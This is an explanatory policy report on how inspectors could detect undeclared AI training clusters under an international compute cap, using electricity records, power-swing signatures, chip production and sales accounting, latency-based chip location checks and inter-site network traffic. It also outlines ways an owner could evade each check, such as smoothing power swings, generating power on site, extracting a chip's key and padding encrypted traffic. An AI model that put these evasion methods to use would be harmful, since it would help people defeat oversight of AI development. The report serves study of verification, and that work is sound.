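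Reporting rules can shorten the list of unexplained loads. Under the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive, data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing power must report their energy use every year, unless they serve only defense or civil protection. A hidden cluster's owner would presumably not report, but a government could remove registered data centers and known factories from utilities' lists of large customers and ask what the remaining customers do. The EU threshold is close to the 400 kW that a 100-day run at the MIRI limit needs, although a slower run would fall well below it.

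Utility records work best alongside satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a normal-looking building may have an abnormal load, and vice versa. A 0.4 MW cluster in a warehouse that otherwise uses 50 kW would multiply electricity use by nine. In a factory that uses 5 MW, it would add 8%, about as much as a new production line might.

### The rhythm of a training run

More frequent power measurements contain more information than monthly bills or hourly readings. In most large training runs, thousands of chips repeat the same short cycle together. Each chip processes its own share of the data, and then all of them exchange results and update the model before any can continue. A chip uses close to its maximum power while calculating, and its power use can drop close to idle during the exchange. Because all the chips do this at the same moment, the whole site's power draw rises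 and falls in each cycle.

Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia studied these swings because they can damage generators and destabilize the grid (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*). The engineers recorded the power draw of a large training job on racks of H100s. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or one swing every five seconds to three every second. They say such swings can reach tens of megawatts within a single data center. In other jobs, power can swing more slowly, down to once every few tens of seconds.

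Some grid operators already see swings like these without equipment inside a data center. Dominion, the utility serving Northern Virginia's large concentration of data centers, has grid sensors that take many readings per second. According to Cheerla, a year of data from these sensors showed a regular cycle at about 0.40 Hz, or one swing every 2.5 seconds. Dominion's engineers first took it for a grid fault and later recognized it as computing work switching between high and low power.

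Dominion's sensors also recorded a faster oscillation, at about 14.7 Hz, that lasted about two hours. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that engineers traced it to one campus among several that shared the affected substations, which shows that a utility can sometimes trace a disturbance to a single customer. The owner confirmed that the site's backup power equipment was the cause, so the oscillation is not evidence of AI training. A method in *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (2026) would make the tracing more systematic, but it needs a sensor where each suspected site joins the grid, and small customers rarely have one.

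*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes that a cluster's power draw drops by about 30% during each exchange, based on published measurements. On that assumption, a 100 MW cluster swings by 30 MW, a 10 MW cluster by 3 MW and a 0.4 MW cluster by 0.12 MW. Southern Company, an American utility, limits such swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. A cluster below roughly 30 MW would stay within that limit without having to reduce its swings, so enforcing the rule would give a utility no reason to investigate it.

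Large data centers also react unusually to grid faults. When the voltage dips, their backup systems may disconnect them from the grid and switch to batteries or generators, sometimes for hours. On July 22, 2026, about 3,800 MW of data center load in the eastern United States disconnected after one fault. Grid operators could list the customers whose demand dropped within a fraction of a second of each fault. But in Texas, cryptocurrency mines caused 28 of the 32 large events of this kind that the grid operator analyzed, and no traditional data center caused any. A training cluster also doesn't strictly need backup power, since it can save its progress regularly and restart after an outage.

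### Smoothing the swings away

AI companies are now removing these swings for ordinary engineering reasons. Software can keep the chips' power use high by giving them pointless calculations while they exchange data. Newer Nvidia chips have a setting that does something similar in hardware. Batteries in the racks can instead charge during each exchange and discharge while the chips calculate.

| Method | Where engineers tried it | Cost | Effect on the swings |
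|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's software, Firefly | Nvidia chips | Under 5% of performance, plus processor time for monitoring | Can hold chips at up to their full rated power |
| Minimum power setting on Nvidia's GB200 | Simulation with a real training trace, minimum set at 90% | 10.5% more energy | At least 20% of each chip's rated power can remain |
| Meta's software | A 150 MW site with 83,000 GB200 chips | Under 3% of performance | No visible training swings |
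| Rack batteries | Simulation with a real training trace | Extra equipment, little wasted energy | Depends on the size of the batteries |

The Meta result matters most for detection because it comes from a real site and the remedy is so easy to apply. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) explains that an engineer switches the program on with a single setting, and it then runs artificial work that draws up to about 800 extra watts per chip. A compliant company may run the same software to satisfy its utility, so finding it there would not be suspicious.

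Smoothing the swings in a cluster's power use doesn't hide its total consumption. Artificial work increases the total, and batteries leave the average roughly unchanged. Both make the load look even flatter in hourly readings. The owner therefore loses very little by smoothing, but still has to explain why the building uses so much electricity day and night.

### Training or serving users?

A searcher who finds a data center also needs to know whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. Hourly readings of its electricity use are weak evidence. Fewer people ask questions at night, so a site that serves one region may use less power then. But a company can serve several time zones or save less urgent work for the night, and either would make the site's power use more even.

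Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a fast meter at the site's main power supply could do better by looking for the regular rhythm of training. But the rhythm drifts, because every cycle has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. A simple test for one fixed frequency found 98% of simulated runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 Hz, a typical amount.

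They therefore divide five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames and measure how strong each frequency is in each frame. The program then searches for a path through the frames that follows a strong frequency without jumping around:

score = average over all frames of (strength of the chosen frequency − penalty for its change since the previous frame)

Training produces a high score because its power use varies strongly at a frequency that changes slowly. Serving users usually doesn't, because the mix of requests keeps changing and spreads the power variations over many frequencies. The method found at least 96% of simulated training runs in a five-minute window, with false alarms in 1% of windows. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to 32%. An ordinary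 15-minute reading averages about 900 training cycles into one number, so it doesn't show the rhythm at all.

A 1% false alarm rate per window would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combine the windows into one decision about the whole period, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. If 10,000 sites had such meters, about ten would trigger a false alarm, which inspectors could handle. The number would be higher in practice, because the alarm can also be triggered by any machine with a steady cycle near one second and by some permitted AI work, such as processing a large batch of documents.

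Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways an owner could disguise the rhythm. After a day of observation, they still detected 87% of the runs that used the most effective method, and in a small experiment that method nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result. They didn't test a battery large enough to flatten the load completely, which they accept would erase the signal at the main meter. Inspectors could then put a meter between the battery and the chips, but only if they had access to the site.

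All the traces in this study are simulated. The model of training power comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), a grid-stability study that used no measurements from the newest data centers because none were public. Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of the power used to serve users and haven't checked it against a real site. The 96% figure is therefore a reason to run a trial at a real data center, but it is too uncertain to base a treaty on.

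Measurements closer to the chip are more convincing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They could tell training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, on AI models their program had not seen before. But this method requires physical access to the chip, so it can't be used to find a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart also expect that classifying a chip's work from its power use will be difficult against a well-resourced state.

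The fast signal is therefore useful mainly after a search has identified a suspected undeclared cluster. A cooperative utility could install a better meter on the supply line of an unexplained 10 MW customer without entering the building, but it would not do this for every hotel and cold store in the country.

### When the utility won't help

Everything above assumes that the searcher can see the utility's data. A cooperative government can arrange this access within legal limits. A foreign government that is hiding a cluster probably controls the utility too and can alter or withhold the records.

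National electricity totals wouldn't reveal an undeclared cluster. China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of roughly 1,100 GW. A 10 MW cluster would account for about 0.001% of that, and a 1 GW site for less than 0.1%. The error in any outside estimate of Chinese consumption would be far larger.

Foreign searchers have to rely on what the power supply looks like from above. A site that needs 100 MW usually has its own substation and high-voltage line, and an analyst can follow the line from a power plant to a building with no obvious need for that much power. A 10 MW site can often use the same kind of medium-voltage line as a factory. Nighttime satellite images are a poor clue because they show outdoor lamps, and a data center with few employees doesn't need many.

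An owner can also avoid utility records by generating electricity on site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively straightforward at any scale. They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power may make this normal, and an off-grid site would then attract less attention.

Generating power on site keeps a cluster's electricity use out of the utility's records, but the fuel supply leaves other evidence. A diesel generator produces about 4 kWh per liter of fuel. A 0.4 MW cluster would burn about 2,400 liters a day, so it would need only one 30,000-liter tanker every 12 days, which neighbors wouldn't find strange. A 10 MW cluster would need two tankers a day for the whole run. A 100 MW cluster would need 20 a day, so the owner would have to use a gas pipeline instead, and the gas company would have records of the site's fuel use.

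Generators also add heat. At an efficiency of 35–40%, a site that makes 10 MW of electricity from fuel releases 25 to 29 MW of heat in total, some of it through exhaust stacks hot enough that a thermal camera might detect them. A nuclear reactor would avoid the regular fuel deliveries, but building one is a larger and more closely watched project than building the data center. A cluster beside an existing power plant would be harder to notice because the cooling towers and power lines are already there. The grid operator would see the plant deliver less power than before, but a foreign observer probably wouldn't.

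### China's search for bitcoin mines

The closest real test of such a search took place in China in 2021, when the government banned cryptocurrency mining. Chinese authorities had access that foreign inspectors would lack. In Inner Mongolia they opened a hotline for reporting mines, and in Sichuan they ordered power companies to look for mines among their customers and cut off their power.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining was just under half in the spring of 2021, zero that July and August, about 22% in September, and still about 21% in January 2022. Bitcoin mining worldwide used more than 10 GW at the time, so a fifth of it was more than 2 GW, enough to power over 200 clusters of 10 MW each.

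These figures are uncertain because they come from the internet addresses of miners in certain mining pools, groups that combine their computing and share the proceeds, and miners can disguise their addresses. The Cambridge researchers thought many had probably kept working throughout the summer and hidden their location, in which case the zero is wrong. They also said that many of the remaining miners avoided the authorities by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over small, scattered sites.

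Cryptocurrency mining is only partly comparable to AI training. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can put ten in each of a hundred sheds and lose almost nothing, whereas the chips in an ordinary training cluster need fast connections to each other. The surviving mines are therefore weak evidence about whether a single 100 MW site could have escaped detection. Local officials may also not have searched very hard, since mines were good customers for surplus hydropower. On the other hand, the miners were private operators hiding from their own government, whereas a state hiding a cluster from foreigners would have the cooperation of its power companies.

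## Can AI chips be counted and traced to where they run?

Satellites and power meters can find a cluster only after someone has built it. Inspectors could instead start with the chips. Every AI chip comes from a company that normally keeps records of what it makes and sells. If inspectors could establish where all the chips went, nobody could run a large hidden cluster, even in an ordinary-looking building.

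Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centers, but they think chips are the better target and expect tracking them to be more reliable. Secret data centers may be hard to find, while very few companies can make the chips, so inspectors would have only a few factories to watch. Chips are also closer than buildings to what an agreement would regulate. And if developers learn to train one model across many small sites, no single building has to be large enough to attract attention, but the developers still need the chips. Inspectors would establish where the chips are on a starting date, from declarations and visits or by watching the factories. They would then use cameras or devices on the chips to make sure that none go missing.

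### From the lithography machine to the buyer

A lithography machine uses light to print circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The chip factory cuts each finished wafer into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply the logic dies with data. Advanced packaging joins logic and memory into a single unit, which an assembler mounts in a server.

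Koopmanschap and Barten list the companies at the table's first four steps. The last column gives records such companies would normally have.

| Step | Companies | Records inspectors could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML alone | Where each machine stands, and service visits to it |
| Advanced logic | TSMC makes almost all of it | Wafers started, dies that passed testing, and the customer |
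| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks delivered to each packaging plant |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no alternative at comparable scale or yield | Finished chips |
| Server assembly | Several, including Supermicro, Dell and Asus | Serial numbers in each server, and the delivery address |
| Cloud rental and resale | Dozens of smaller cloud companies and an unknown number of resellers | Invoices and customs forms |

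Inspectors could check these records against each other. An H100 contains five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a packaging plant that received 5 million stacks and reported 900,000 H100s would have to account for the other 500,000 stacks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a first attempt to estimate, from public information, how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use. It measures memory in dollars, which is too coarse for counting stacks. Inspectors would also need to see the chips that failed testing, because a plant could otherwise report working chips as faulty.

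After packaging, the records get worse and there are far more companies to ask. Nvidia often sells to server assemblers and distributors, and Epoch AI explains that Nvidia books the sale when this first customer receives the hardware, so its sales ledger may not show who ended up with the chip.

### Chips made minus chips found

Chip accounting uses these records to calculate how many chips could be in hidden clusters:

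largest possible number of hidden chips = chips made − chips located − chips shown to be scrapped

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for eleven clusters of 10,000. The remaining chips could have been in a warehouse awaiting installation rather than hidden. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its review had found no evidence of diversion, as UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reported.

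Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's global total of 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. Both figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents, which it described as about 5% of the total. That puts the total near 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is smaller, since one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100s.

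Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to others, some of them smaller companies that Epoch AI hasn't listed. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They use that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

That limit of a million H100-equivalents doesn't help much with large clusters, because satellites can already detect them. A cluster of a million H100s would draw about 1.4 GW, more than any site in operation today, and satellites can detect far smaller sites. The limit is also much too loose for small clusters, because it would allow a hundred clusters of 10,000. But chip accounting does limit the total across all hidden sites, which a satellite search can't do.

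To rule out even one hidden cluster, the count has to be extremely accurate. An error of 1% in 20 million is 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000 or nearly 700 of the 290-chip clusters that could complete a 100-day run at the MIRI limit. The error that inspectors can tolerate is:

tolerable error = size of the cluster ÷ total number of chips

To detect an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips, a count would have to be accurate to within 0.05%. For 290 chips, it would have to be accurate to within about 0.0015%, or one chip in 70,000. The error that Epoch AI corrected in April, which came from failing to subtract one company's chips properly, was a hundred times too large to meet the first standard.

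Epoch AI did not design its estimates to meet such a standard. It estimates chip totals mainly from revenue and average prices, then divides them among owners using company statements and analysts' estimates. For instance, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft and infers the company's Nvidia chip count from that share. Even for CoreWeave, a cloud company that publishes unusually detailed figures, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval at the end of 2025 runs from 507,000 to 534,000 chips, a range of 27,000.

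Inspectors with access to factory records and serial numbers could count production far more accurately than this. Locating the chips would still be difficult, partly because many are in transit or waiting to be installed. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were in operation, assuming that installation takes three months. If that is right, about a fifth of the AI computing capacity sold was in trucks, warehouses and unfinished data centers for ordinary reasons. Nvidia also had $21 billion of inventory at the time, which these totals exclude. Inspectors would need to see those chips too, or halt shipments while they counted.

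The total is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity doubles every nine months. Figures in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* imply sales of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales then grew at Epoch AI's rate, the total would pass 50 million by the end of 2026, and a 1% error in the count would be more than 500,000 H100-equivalents.

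The number of scrapped chips is the smallest term in the calculation but may be the easiest to falsify. Owners do retire old chips, and Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet within a year. An owner could hide chips by reporting them as scrapped, so inspectors would have to watch the destruction or examine the remains.

### Why the owner's name isn't an address

Even a perfect list of chip owners would not show where the chips run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover location, since companies often build data centers outside their home countries. Some sites have several owners. The owner is also often not the user, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies.

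Honest owners could tell inspectors where their chips are, and declarations from the largest companies would probably cover most of the stock quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest buyers, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, own about 60% of all Nvidia computing capacity. Inspectors would then have to visit the sites and count the chips. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia capacity would be harder to account for, since it is spread over many smaller owners and Epoch AI knows of no complete breakdown.

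Customs records help narrow down which country AI chips are in. Using them, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The records don't show which building the chips are in, and they miss chips that smugglers declare as something else.

The best public list of addresses is Epoch AI's map of large data centers, which covered an estimated 45% of global capacity in November 2026. If inspectors had located 45% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the formula would leave about 11 million as possibly hidden. Almost all of these are surely in ordinary commercial use, but inspectors can't subtract them from the possibly hidden total until someone locates them.

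### What chip smuggling shows about tracing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so chip smuggling is the best available test of how well a government can track chips that someone wants to hide. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world total and a third of China's AI computing capacity, and would be enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

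Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. It then averaged the two simulations to get the final figure.

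The agreement between the two methods offers limited reassurance because both ranges are so wide. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumes 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second borrows many of its assumptions from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that estimated 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Starting from the CNAS figure, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025.

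The largest prosecution concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to an intermediary, which passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips. According to the indictment, the intermediary bought more servers than it could have stored or used, which a seller could notice without any special technology. The government has charged 17 people in six investigations, according to a joint statement in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes alleged smuggling through legitimate-looking companies, relabeled goods and transit through Southeast Asia.

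The same statement describes how the Megaspeed case developed. Monitoring systems at the Commerce Department flagged suspicious activity in 2024. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June they visited Megaspeed with the Singapore police, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. But a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had allowed them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. In November 2026, the Justice Department confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

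Most of the evidence in these cases came from sales records, site visits and reporters. Reporters could interview the sellers partly because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen noted that in 2024 the news site The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. A private group building one cluster for itself wouldn't need to advertise for customers, so reporters would have much less to find.

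Allen also cites reports that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming passed off other servers as the ones they had already shipped to China. Inspectors can make this harder by arriving without notice and checking something difficult to copy, such as a secret key inside the chip.

Tracing has also been slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but didn't visit it until June 2025. Even if the investigation began at the very end of 2024, a 100-day training run could have started and finished before the visit. A compute cap would probably make investigations faster, because manufacturers would have to share records routinely and any undeclared cluster would be illegal wherever it was. Still, hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents probably got through even though the United States had a strong interest in stopping these shipments and good access to the main seller.

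### Chinese chips and secret factories

No outside body counts the AI chips that China makes for its own use. They don't cross a border, so they don't appear in customs records, and estimates rely on company statements, press reports and analysts. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives only a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend 910B chips made by Huawei in 2024. Huawei has since become the main source of AI computing capacity in China, measured by the rated speed of its chips (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026)). Epoch AI attributes Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, not to individual owners.

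By Voronoi's figures, Huawei shipped about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, around 3% of the total for the companies it lists. If an outside estimate of Huawei's shipments were 10% too low, about 13,000 H100-equivalents would go uncounted each quarter, enough for a new cluster of more than 10 MW.

China or another state could also try to build a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for the most advanced AI chips would be too large and complex to build secretly today, and they expect this to hold for the next few years. If caps are lowered, less advanced chips from a simpler factory might be enough to break the rules. Even then, they argue, the factory would be bigger and easier to find than the data center it supplied. They don't support this with measurements, but it seems plausible, since only one company makes EUV machines and very few have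 mastered the other steps.

Undeclared production at a known factory seems the more realistic risk. The government could report fewer wafers than the factory processed and keep the chips from the rest. Outside estimates of the factory's capacity would not be accurate enough to reveal a difference of a few percent, so inspectors would have to count wafers and rejects inside the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track, and China would have to accept this rule for its own factories.

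Foreign equipment makers could supply some of the missing information. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that China will account for about 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026, and that a bill before Congress would require companies like ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines there. A company that services a machine knows where it is and may learn how heavily the factory uses it. If China replaces foreign machines with its own, this source of information will disappear.

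### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Chips could also help to prove where they are. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, a server at a known location sends a chip a message over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, and each exchange covers the distance twice, so:

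greatest possible distance = (time until the reply − the chip's processing time) × 100 km per millisecond

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area down, because the chip must be within range of all of them. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't be sped up.

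The location estimate is more precise when the server is closer and the cable runs more directly. Every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the possible distance. A distant server can at best confirm the country or region, while a server near a declared data center could confirm that a chip is within perhaps 20 km, if the whole exchange took 0.2 milliseconds. That would show that the chip was still in the right area, but not whether it was in the declared building or a warehouse down the road.

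Scher and Thiergart see the private key as the main weakness. Someone who extracted it from a chip in a hidden cluster could answer the messages from an approved location. They expect chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method, especially against another state.

A hidden chip can also stay offline. The server then gets no reply, which shows that the chip is missing but not where it went. The chip would remain on the list of possibly hidden ones, and inspectors would have to separate hidden chips from broken ones. If 1% of 20 million chips broke down each year, they would have 200,000 unresponsive chips to examine.

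The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to prevent smuggling, not to enforce a compute cap, would take a limited step toward this kind of tracking. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that are exported or transferred abroad. A remote location check would qualify, but so would periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could prepare for periodic inspections, and the smuggling cases support this concern.

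The industry has publicly disagreed about whether remote checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the checks (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. But on November 30, 2026, it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits. Nvidia had earlier confirmed that the software can identify which country a chip is in (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)).

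As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not yet law. Eastland reports that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed on December 3 to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. If the act becomes law that month, its requirement might not apply until December 2027. The requirement would also exclude chips that stay in the United States, where about 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up. A global cap would need the same checks on American chips, and China would presumably insist on them.

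### Chips sold before tracking begins

Counting and tracing work much better for chips that haven't been made yet. Inspectors can register a new chip at the packaging plant, give it a protected key and follow it to a monitored data center. If it disappears on the way, they know which chip is missing and who had it last. Small thefts in transit remain possible, though, and they matter more under a low cap.

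Most older chips have no secure way to verify their location, so inspectors have to reconstruct their history from invoices, declarations and visits. Some have changed hands several times, smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, and a government that expected an agreement could have set others aside. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a second processor installed alongside an existing chip could check its location, but inspectors would have to find the chip first.

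Older chips will become a smaller share of the total as sales grow, but an H100 that still works in 2030 will be as fast as it is today, and 290 of them will still be able to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, the same chips will become more useful to someone breaking the rules.

When tracking starts therefore matters, even if a cap comes much later. At the growth rate Epoch AI gives, companies would sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and more than 80 million in 2027. Every chip that leaves the factory unregistered adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to search for.

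## Can network traffic or other emissions reveal a training run?

Chips used in a training run have to exchange data with each other, even if they no longer appear in any sales record. This traffic is heavy and regular, so an eavesdropper might recognize it, but nearly all of it stays inside the building when the chips are at one site.

### What leaves the building

Servers built around the H100 usually have a network port for each chip that can send 400 gigabits (400 billion bits) per second. The 290 chips that could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days could send each other up to 116,000 gigabits per second. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an outside observer can't see this internal traffic. They describe the traffic that enters or leaves the cluster as modest and intermittent, and list dataset downloads, software updates and uploads of saved models. Staff who work remotely would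 add a little more.

A training run could require little traffic into or out of the site. Training takes about six operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights) for each token, a piece of text about four characters long. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore process about 1.7 trillion tokens, or 7 terabytes of text. An ordinary 1 Gbit/s business connection could download that in about 15 hours. The finished model, at 2 bytes per parameter, is 200 gigabytes and would take under half an hour to send. Images and video would take up far more space, but many companies move large video files too.

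The owner could also avoid sending anything over the internet. A large hard drive holds 7 terabytes, so someone could carry the data in and the model out. Koopmanschap and Barten note that disconnecting the training network from the internet removes the outside signal, and that sending the data through ordinary channels disguises it. The main drawback of disconnecting is that engineers have to work on site.

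Inspectors inside a building could watch its internal network traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner declared. The paper lists both the devices and the analysis software as open research problems. Even a perfect tap would help only after inspectors had found the cluster and gained access to it.

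### When the chips are at several sites

If an owner spreads a training run over several sites, some of the data the sites exchange has to travel over outside cables. Large companies already seem to train this way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples and shows a group of Google data centers in Iowa and Nebraska.

The amount of traffic depends on the size of the model and how often the sites exchange updates. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of AI training, says that a step-by-step method for making such estimates is still largely missing. The estimates below are illustrative and don't come from any published study. They use this formula:

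average rate = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 × share of the update sent ÷ seconds between exchanges

For the 100-billion-parameter model, a full update is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending one every 10 seconds takes 160 Gbit/s per site. If the sites instead exchange a quarter of that data every 5,000 seconds (83 minutes), the average falls to 0.08 Gbit/s per site, 2,000 times less. Kryś and colleagues similarly say that low-communication training can cut traffic between chips by a factor of 1,000 or more.

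| How the sites share the work | Average rate per site, each way | Data per day, each way | Who else sends this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update every 10 seconds | 160 Gbit/s | 1,700 terabytes | Large data centers and internet companies |
| Each site holds part of the model | about 31 Gbit/s | 330 terabytes | Data centers and large research institutes |
| Quarter of an update every 5,000 seconds | 0.08 Gbit/s | 0.9 terabytes | Many ordinary businesses |

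The middle row is for pipeline training, in which each site holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) explains that these results are typically much smaller than full updates. The 31 Gbit/s figure is for a model that passes 10,000 numbers per token to the next site and finishes its 1.7 trillion tokens in 100 days. The other two rows are for two sites, and with many sites, a common way of combining updates nearly doubles their rates.

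Offices, factories and warehouses don't ordinarily need to send 160 Gbit/s. If a building that looked like a warehouse ordered a connection that fast, the network operator would probably ask why. The same traffic would be unremarkable from a known data center. Frequent exchanges are therefore most revealing at small sites, which satellites and power records are also most likely to miss.

Infrequent exchanges wouldn't stand out anywhere. A rate of 0.08 Gbit/s equals about 16 high-definition video streams, or 8% of a 1 Gbit/s connection. A hospital that copies its scans to a remote archive could send as much. *GeoMesh* (2026) measured 0.94 Gbit/s between two of Microsoft's cloud regions, in Western Europe and eastern Norway. At that speed, the quarter update would take about seven minutes, and the link would be free for the other 76 minutes. A full update would take 28 minutes, so the link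 couldn't carry one every 10 seconds.

Legitimate training across multiple sites is becoming more common, which will make false alarms more likely. *ScaleAcross* (2026) reports that AI organizations are increasingly exploring it, partly to make better use of their chips and to keep data in its home country. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) proposes extending it to separate institutions that each own a few chips. But some traffic between sites may be easy to recognize as legitimate. *GeoPipe* (2025), for example, connected 64 Huawei chips in three data centers through a specially designed optical network. An evader would have good reason to avoid such unusual equipment and accept slower training over ordinary connections.

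### What encryption hides

The owner would presumably encrypt everything sent between sites, so an eavesdropper couldn't read the updates or tell them from a backup by their content. But ordinary encryption doesn't hide how much data the sites exchange, when they exchange it, or the network addresses at each end.

This information might still distinguish a training run from other traffic. Sites that share a run send and receive similar amounts of data, in bursts of nearly constant size, and always with the same few partners. A backup flows mostly in one direction, and a site that answers users' questions connects to thousands of addresses. But companies also keep copies of a database in several cities, and these copies may update each other on a regular schedule. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often an operator would confuse these updates with a training run.

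The owner of a low-communication run could disguise its traffic pattern at little expense by filling the gaps with random data, so that the connection carries a steady 1 Gbit/s. Relays in other countries could hide the final destination, although the first network operator would still see how much data leaves the building. An owner who leases a private fiber can encrypt the optical signal itself, so that it looks the same whether or not the sites are exchanging data.

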